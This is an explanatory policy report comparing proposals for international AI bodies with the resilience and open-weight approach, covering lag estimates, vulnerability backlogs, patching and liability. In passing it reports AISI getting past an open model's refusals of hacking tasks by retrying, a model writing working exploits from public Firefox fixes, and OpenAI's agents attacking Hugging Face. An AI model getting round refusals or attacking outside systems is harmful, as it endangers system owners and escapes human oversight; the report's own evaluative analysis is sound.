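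The United Nations has had a scientific panel on AI since 2025. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, while Belfield wants an International AI Agency with inspectors. Two other papers propose joint laboratories. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) would give one laboratory a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China build a competitor to both.

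| | Members | Money | Votes | Access | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | 40 experts | UN support | General Assembly appoints the experts | Existing research | None |
| International AI Organization | Any state, perhaps starting with a few | Not settled | Several options, with seats for leading AI states | National regulators; companies if their government asks | Bans on trade in AI products and chips |
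| International AI Agency | Probably American allies first | Not settled | Not settled | Company documents, later data centres | No advanced chips |
| MAGIC | The United States, China and any others | Member states, no sum given | Not settled | Its own laboratory; cloud companies block large runs elsewhere | No chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment |
| Middle-power project | States other than the United States and China | Cash, chips, data or staff | Left to the founders | Members can use the models | None |

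The proposals are much clearer about sanctions than about money and votes, which governments would probably argue over most.

### The UN's scientific panel

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It reviews existing research, much as the UN's climate panel does, and has no right to see a company's unpublished tests.

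The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. By February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, the United States had turned against the idea and insisted on a recorded vote. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the result as 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The American delegate called the panel and an associated forum for governments a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". America's allies, Russia and China voted in favour, according to the Inquirer.

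The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). The preliminary report describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

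A panel like this could still make a treaty more likely. In the earlier bargaining example, a deal between the United States and China depended on how likely each thought a catastrophe was, and a source both trusted might bring their estimates closer together. The American vote suggests that Washington does not yet trust this panel. An annual report is also slow for a fast-moving subject, although the panel may publish shorter briefs in between.

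### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues take civil aviation as their main model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an aircraft. National regulators enforce the international standards. The American regulator, for example, can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it decides that the country falls short of those standards.

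The International AI Organization would check whether each country had a working licensing system. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

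In the strongest version, a country has to write these trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Governments usually need political will to punish a violator, and each hopes that another will bear the cost. Here they would need it only to prevent the punishment, which would be automatic. But if one or two of the biggest markets left, others might follow.

Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties linked to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims. But AI is harder than an airliner to stop at a border. A car designed with help from an uncertified model looks like any other car, and customers can use the model over the internet. The ban on selling chips would therefore probably matter more than the ban on imports.

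Members would also have to agree on what to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the jurisdictions cover the same subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea attach a numerical threshold. Common standards would suit multinational companies, which could then follow one set of rules, and two of Trager's co-authors worked for one such company, Microsoft.

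### Inspecting companies

Belfield's agency would deal with companies and data centres as well as governments. It would start by comparing what companies publish with what they have promised, then monitor data centres remotely, and only much later inspect randomly chosen racks in person. Violators would lose their supply of chips under Belfield's chip treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield thinks a register of advanced chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The register would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips.

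Belfield expects the agency to exclude China at first because of American export controls and fears of Chinese spying. Excluding China would make the agency easier to set up, but its inspectors would have no access to the Chinese developers that American companies most often cite as their reason for racing.

The agency would also promote AI and help spread its benefits. Belfield models this dual role on the IAEA, which both promotes and inspects nuclear power.

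### The Baruch Plan and the IAEA

The first American proposal for controlling nuclear technology went much further than the IAEA. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

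The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control began. It also refused to give up its veto. Each side asked the other to take the bigger risk first. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and held back its own programme. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own in 1949.

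Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any terms. AI would raise much the same problem of who goes first, because the United States is ahead and would be asking China to open its laboratories and stop catching up. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal for MAGIC, the closest modern equivalent to Baruch's authority, does not address this problem or political feasibility more generally.

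The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but owns no mines and runs no power stations. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, and inspectors have no access to their weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel accept inspectors only at particular sites.

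The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections focused on declared material. In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited declared sites while the government worked on a secret weapons programme, and they discovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access, sometimes at a few hours' notice, but countries can decline to sign it.

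Inspectors cannot force their way in. In 1993 North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors see two suspected nuclear waste sites. The agency's board reported this to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006.

Belfield still considers the IAEA a success, and 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. But its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it did not have a standard inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. An AI agency would probably not have decades to build its powers.

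### Comparing uranium with chips

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material needed | About 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Tens of thousands of chips | AI |
| How long it lasts | Plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years | Chips fall behind within a few years | AI |
| Signs of forbidden use | Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is | The same chips do permitted and forbidden work | Nuclear |
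| Copying the product | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone with the weights can copy them | Nuclear |
| Whom to inspect | Mostly countries without the weapon | Mostly the leading countries | Nuclear |

A frontier training run needs a building that satellites can see, whereas the plutonium for one bomb would fit in a suitcase. Belfield argues that a country could not protect itself from a chip embargo by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date. An embargo works better against a country that wants to stay at the frontier than against one that only wants last year's capabilities, which better algorithms make easier to reach on old chips.

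Reactors and data centres look alike from outside, since both are large and need heavy cooling, but it is much easier to check what a reactor is doing. Most power reactors have to shut down for refuelling, so inspectors can count the fuel and seal the core until the next shutdown. They can also calculate how much plutonium the reactor should have made. A small reactor like North Korea's makes roughly one gram a day for each megawatt of heat, so at 25 megawatts for 300 days it makes about 7.5 kg, nearly enough for a bomb by the IAEA's measure. If the operator can account for only 5 kg, inspectors know there is a problem.

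An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has can calculate the most computing it could have done. But that figure would be the same whether the chips had trained a forbidden model or answered customers' questions, and the operator can switch between the two in minutes.

The most damaging difference is probably political. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and wrote rules that exempted their own weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, and Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers' interests in AI diverge. The IAEA's record is therefore better evidence that an agency could supervise countries that import chips than those leading AI development.

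### An inspector refused entry

Suppose an inspector arrives at a data centre that houses 50,000 H100s in a country that imports all its chips. The guards refuse entry, saying the army uses the building.

Under Belfield's design, the inspector works for the international agency, which decides that the country is breaking the rules. Members that make chips then stop selling to the country. But the 50,000 chips in the building keep running and could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the country's share falls to 40% of its former level after a year without imports. The embargo would therefore keep the country from staying at the frontier, but would not stop a run already under way. Belfield also mentions chips that need regular outside approval, like those in Plan A. These would let the agency act at once, provided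 the country could not disable the check.

Under Trager and colleagues' design, the inspector would normally work for the country's own regulator. If a company refuses to cooperate and the government wants to enforce the law, the regulator can withdraw the licence and send the police the same day, faster than any international agency could act. If the government is behind the refusal, the International AI Organization has to notice that the regulator isn't doing its job and withdraw the country's certificate, which triggers the trade bans. If the army actually controls the project, the organisation has no jurisdiction, because the design covers only civilian AI. A government could exploit this by moving a suspicious project into its defence ministry.

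Both designs would fail if the data centre were in Texas, because Nvidia is an American company and few countries would stop buying American software over a refused inspection.

### One laboratory for the world

MAGIC, the consortium exempt from Miotti's proposed compute cap, would avoid some of these problems by having only one place to watch. Members would make cloud companies enforce the cap everywhere else. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the laboratory somewhere like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. The laboratory's computers would have no internet connection. Staff would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, and promise not to do similar work after leaving.

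The researchers would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4 that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would move on to slightly stronger models, and if not, they would stop and wait for new ideas. Members would share scientific discoveries at first, and later profits too. Cognitive emulation, one of the approaches that Hausenloy and colleagues mention, was a research programme at Miotti's company, Conjecture.

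Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, to show that large projects can keep secrets. The public did not find out, but Soviet spies did and passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. An AI laboratory would have an even harder task, because a thief who took the weights would have the finished product.

### A joint project of middle powers

The proposal by Abecassis and colleagues, published through Oxford University, responds to a different worry. A country that relies on American or Chinese AI can lose access to it, and one that refuses to use it may fall behind economically and militarily. The US export controls on Fable and Mythos, seven months after the proposal came out, made the risk of losing access much less theoretical.

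Countries that cannot afford to develop frontier AI alone might be able to do so together. The blueprint forecasts that the largest training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and could get rights to the models in proportion to their contributions, much as CERN, the European physics laboratory, asks larger members to pay more. The project would have a few main sites, and its managers could make most decisions without waiting for every government to agree.

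The European Union already plans five computing centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If all 500,000 chips matched an H100 and worked together efficiently, they could do about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, around three times as much as Grok 4's training run. Europe could match a frontier run of 2025 or 2026, but it would struggle to keep up after that, because OpenAI already had more than three times that much computing power at the end of 2025. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the members would need much more investment, and suggest concentrating on reliability and new methods that need less compute.

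They are also optimistic about staffing. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as working in or coming from countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have settled in California, and it's unclear how many would leave well-paid jobs there. The members would still depend on American-designed chips, so Washington could obstruct the project.

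The project would add another developer to the race, despite the blueprint's promise of responsible development. In the earlier risk-budget example, a fourth company with the same monthly risk as each of the other three would raise the total from 40% to about 50%. The project would reduce this danger only if it were much more careful than the others, or if its members used their new influence to secure limits on all developers.

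### Objections to international bodies

A veto could stop any of these bodies from acting. The IAEA's board has no veto, but its serious cases go to the Security Council, where five countries have one. Trager and colleagues avoid the Security Council by relying on trade laws in each member country. They also suggest reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, or giving some countries more votes. Leading states might refuse to join without such privileges, but the privileges would give them a large say in whether they themselves had broken the rules.

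New organisations are also slow to start. An advisory body recommended the UN panel in September 2024, and the panel's preliminary report came out 22 months later, even though the panel has only 40 members and no enforcement powers. An AI agency could save time by borrowing staff from national institutes, or by starting without a treaty, as the non-profit that manages internet domain names did. Without a treaty, though, it might have to wait for governments to accept its authority.

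Companies and governments will worry about leaks, especially of training methods. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave the closest inspections to national regulators, and the international body would mainly see the standards. Even the standards can depend on secret knowledge, because a sensible compute threshold depends on how efficient the best algorithms are. Regulators could report that efficiency to the body without explaining how the algorithms work. The IAEA had a similar problem with intelligence reports and dealt with it by showing them to very few staff and punishing leaks. Trager and colleagues doubt that such measures would fully solve the problem for AI.

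Poorer countries have had little part in any of this. According to a UN count cited by Fudan University, 118 countries have taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. They could easily see a chip agreement as a way for rich countries to keep AI for themselves, and a similar complaint is common about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International AI Organization would inspect companies on behalf of governments that could not afford their own experts, so a country need not lose its certificate for lack of money. The plans for Belfield's agency and MAGIC both include promises to share AI's benefits. These promises would be more convincing if the plans specified each country's share and what it could do if the others did not deliver.

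This matters most for MAGIC, because its members would give up the right to build advanced AI themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but, for security reasons, few to take part in the most sensitive research. Most members would therefore depend on a laboratory they could not enter, under voting rules that nobody has written. The Oxford project would leave its members free to buy from others, and Abecassis and colleagues argue that governments with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a technology. That is a reasonable argument for preferring a joint project to a national one, but it is weaker if there are no other projects to buy from.

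### OpenAI's proposal and the national institutes

On 13 May 2026, just before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should help coordinate the leading AI projects, partly so that the world could slow frontier development when necessary. In another policy statement, OpenAI promises to argue for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

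OpenAI has not said who would vote, who would pay or what would happen to a company that refused to slow down. As one of the leading projects, OpenAI would probably have a lot of influence over the organisation, which could also hold back OpenAI's Chinese competitors. Altman and Pachocki warn in the same essay against a future in which a few institutions control most AI capability, so they presumably do not want something like MAGIC. They also expect AI to be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028, 21 months after they wrote the essay. The UN took longer than that to get from recommending a panel to the panel's preliminary report.

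The people best qualified to staff such an organisation mostly work for national institutes. Ten governments and the EU's AI Office have been building a network of these institutes since 2024, without China. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint tests, but the British and American ones need companies' consent to examine their models. Both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025.

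The EU's AI Office is different because the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. It acts for 27 countries, which makes it the closest existing body to an international AI inspectorate. Its powers depend on companies wanting to keep their access to the EU market, and the International AI Organization would rely on market access in the same way.

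## The rival approach: wider access, transparency and resilience

Licences, caps, treaties and inspectorates rely on controlling a few places, such as leading laboratories, big data centres and chip factories. Opponents think this will fail because dangerous capabilities will spread anyway. They would rather strengthen society's defences, keep many developers in business, and punish people and companies that cause harm.

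### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known statement of this position. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published it with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. Resilience means society's ability to withstand the misuse or failure of AI and to recover from it.

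*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, argues for resilience over nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nonproliferation has a single point of failure. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, the controls stop working everywhere, and a country that relied on them has nothing else in place. Software updates and checks on orders for synthetic DNA protect people no matter who built the AI an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

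Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is internet security. Computer worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems and paying people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Automatic tools that anyone can download have long been better than people at finding flaws, but they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful.

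Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, holds a similar view. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. The "d" also stands for decentralised, because he distrusts plans that need one trusted authority.

Companies that favour open-weight models add that openness is a protection. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes a letter that Microsoft organised in July and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", whereas outsiders can examine an open model and find its weaknesses. They have commercial reasons to say this. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft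 and Amazon rent out the computers. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign.

The position depends on four claims: that controls on a few developers do not fully contain the technology, that these controls sacrifice many benefits and much freedom, that defenders can prepare in time, and that disclosure and liability are enough to keep developers careful.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

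Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag are based on when a closed model first did as well as a leading open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a combined index of general ability. Epoch AI has its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index that covers only cyber skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 hacking tasks and simulated company networks to attack.

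| Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI | 2 at its release in November, 3 by 3 December |
| General (Raschka) | Amazon's Ergo | 6 |
| General (Epoch AI) | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Task length (Mozilla) | The best available | 4.4 |
| Hacking (AISI) | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
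| Hacking (Barry) | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The gap in hacking has narrowed, since AISI measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

These figures probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train on. Single benchmarks can be even more misleading. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, but it is half a year behind on Barry's broader index. Raschka compares only public models, and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI also warns that its results do not show whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

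### What a licence gains if people can download the model later

People who download a model can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Price is no obstacle either, since a long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6.

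Suppose a licence makes a company hold back a finished model for two months while defenders use it, and an equally capable open model arrives six months after the closed one was ready. Criminals can start trying to trick the closed model in month two, and they get an unguarded one in month six. The licence has given defenders two extra months before criminals can try to misuse the closed model, but it hasn't delayed the open one. If the open developer relies on distilling the closed model, however, it also has to wait for the release, so its model arrives in month eight.

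Extending the licence to open-weight models would help only if it covered Chinese ones. The best American open model, Ergo, is about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an American ban would remove only the weaker model. Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

This is a serious objection to licensing the release of models, but a much weaker one to licensing training and internal use. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, began during OpenAI's internal tests. If the worry is that a company will lose control of the most capable system in existence, there is still reason to regulate that company even if others will reach the same level six months later.

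A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much AI improves in that time. If the length of the tasks that AI can finish doubles every four months, a model six months behind can finish tasks about a third as long as the leading model can. If the doubling took only two months, it could finish tasks an eighth as long. Defenders would then have the same six months to prepare for a much bigger change.

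### Finding flaws and fixing them

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The best evidence on how well they use it comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners use Mythos to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. The security site Openwall (2026) preserved the May results, and Anthropic (2026) published the November results.

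| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers are the people who look after open-source software, often as volunteers. Between these dates, the number of reports grew by about 650 a month, while maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month. At that rate, the 4,458 flaws outstanding in November would take almost four years to fix, even if Anthropic sent no more. It will probably send many more, because its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws and outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them.

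The backlog is somewhat less serious than its size suggests, because many reports are recent and some are wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Checking the reports took time that the maintainer could have spent on repairs.

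VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, puts the number of fixes at only 217. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, this is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have issued a patch. The larger figure is therefore probably the better measure. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it attributes to Anthropic. This is reassuring, but Anthropic keeps the details of most unfixed flaws secret, and attackers with a downloadable model as good as Mythos could find them.

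Organisations with paid security staff have done far better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." AI has made flaws easy to find, but people still have to check and repair them. A longer delay would help volunteers much more if somebody also paid for that work.

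### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects nobody until people install it. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to figures from Moody's (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Attackers are much faster, and the security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

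As a rough test, suppose organisations install patches at a steady rate with a median of 87 days, and every patch is ready on the day the closed model appears. After two months, which was Kimi's lag at release, 62% of organisations would still be exposed, falling to 38% after four months and 21% after six and a half. A longer lag would therefore protect many organisations, but even the longest in the table would leave about a fifth of all organisations exposed. In reality, maintainers also need time to write the patches.

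Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Most organisations update far more slowly than Firefox does. Zorz's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports that between 86% and 97% of open serious flaws at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old. Those figures make firms look slower than they are, because they leave out flaws that were fixed quickly.

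So far, attackers have mostly not used AI. It appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that better ordinary security is worth paying for anyway.

Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, replied that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan writes of society's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." The 2026 figures support this view for companies like Mozilla, but not for hospitals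 or volunteer maintainers.

### Viruses and runaway AI

Software is the easy case, because a patch can reach millions of machines within hours. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation, which was very fast for a vaccine but still longer than any of the lags measured above.

Resilience to an engineered virus therefore has to come mostly from measures already in place. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which an AI model's advice does not provide. They suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for gaps. These measures would be worth having under a licensing system too. But a single successful attack could kill millions of people, so the argument for also holding back the model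 is much stronger than for hacking.

Resilience offers the least protection against an AI system far more capable than the people defending against it. Kapoor and Narayanan, who advocate resilience, doubt that AI will develop this way. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years will find resilience inadequate, however good the software patches are.

### The costs of control

Kapoor and Narayanan regard a government intervention as more "extraordinary" if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people other than those who cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By these criteria, the June ban on Fable and Mythos was about as extraordinary as an intervention can be. A licence that Congress enacted after hearings would at least go through normal lawmaking.

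Supporters of wider access also fear that controls would escalate. Restricting a few companies does not keep an ability scarce if people can download a model that has it, so the government would next want to restrict open weights, and then perhaps the movement of researchers. MIRI's draft agreement would ban some kinds of research, so this fear seems reasonable. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mainly protects its user, while a hacking model is as useful for attack as for defence.

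Customers can run open models privately and cheaply, and no supplier can withdraw them, a protection Anthropic's customers lacked in June. But some popular examples of open models are far below the thresholds in the current bills. Mozilla, for instance, describes speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants offline. A frontier licence would mainly restrict a few companies' freedom to publish their largest models, and everyone else's freedom to use them.

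### Disclosure without permission

California and New York make developers disclose what they are doing without making them ask permission. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

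New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the legislature's proposed ban on developers releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
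| Who receives reports | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Approval before release | No | No |

Under either law, a company can write a weak framework, follow it faithfully and release a dangerous model. Both laws forbid it to lie about what it has done, but the fines are tiny for a company that spends billions on computing. A false statement about safety might cost it more in lost customers and shareholder lawsuits than in fines.

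Disclosure is still worthwhile because it costs little and gives legislators evidence for stronger rules if such rules are needed. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people on both sides of the debate support transparency, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers. When they wrote in 2026, they were still waiting for concrete federal action on any of these measures.

### Can liability do the rest?

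In American law, a victim who sues a developer usually has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Liability is attractive because no official has to decide in advance which models are safe. A company that expects to pay for accidents will look for risks itself, and it knows its models better than any regulator does.

This works badly for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping to cause a $10 trillion pandemic, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $5 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be an excellent investment for society, but it would cost the company four times its expected loss. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if any insurer could cover so much. Gabriel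 Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The attack on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage, would be an obvious candidate.

Liability is also awkward for supporters of open models. Few developers would publish their weights if they had to pay for any harm people did with them, but if developers were never liable, victims could sue only the attacker, who may be anonymous or penniless. In January 2025, Buterin leaned towards making users liable. He also raised the idea of charging the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over, to encourage them to secure it, though an owner such as a hospital might reasonably object to paying for having been hacked.

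Disclosure and liability both depend on the authorities being able to find and punish a company, so they work best on the same few developers that a licence would cover. American courts can do little about weights that a Chinese company has put online.

### Mixed policies and where they still conflict

Many people on each side accept parts of the other's programme. Kapoor and Narayanan call export controls on chips a modest intervention, and think that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time. Buterin, who distrusts central authority, suggested that if liability proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time. Chips would keep running only with weekly approval from several international bodies. IFP combines its conditional rule for pacing with investment in cyber and biological defences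 and at least $84 million a year for CAISI. It also wants to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that governments are likely to misuse.

Even developers who publish their models' weights can stage a release. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But with a median patching time of 87 days, only about a tenth of organisations would install a patch within two weeks.

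A sensible combination would require licences for training and internal use of the most capable models, where losing control is the main danger. It would also require disclosure, give defenders early access to new models, and pay maintainers to fix the flaws those models find. Open-weight models several months behind the frontier would remain legal.

Somebody would still have to decide whether any model is too dangerous to publish. Nobody can recall published weights, so delaying their release is not a safe compromise for a model that could help start a pandemic.

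Distillation would also remain contentious. The companies that signed July's letter defended it as an ordinary technique, while Anthropic and IFP want action against large-scale copying of American models. Preventing such copying would lengthen the lag and give defenders more time, but it would also hold back many of the smaller developers that supporters of openness want to keep in business.

Early access for defenders also needs a gatekeeper, because officials or companies have to choose who qualifies. That adds to the concentration of power over AI. A volunteer maintainer or a small foreign hospital may need the help most but be the least likely to qualify.
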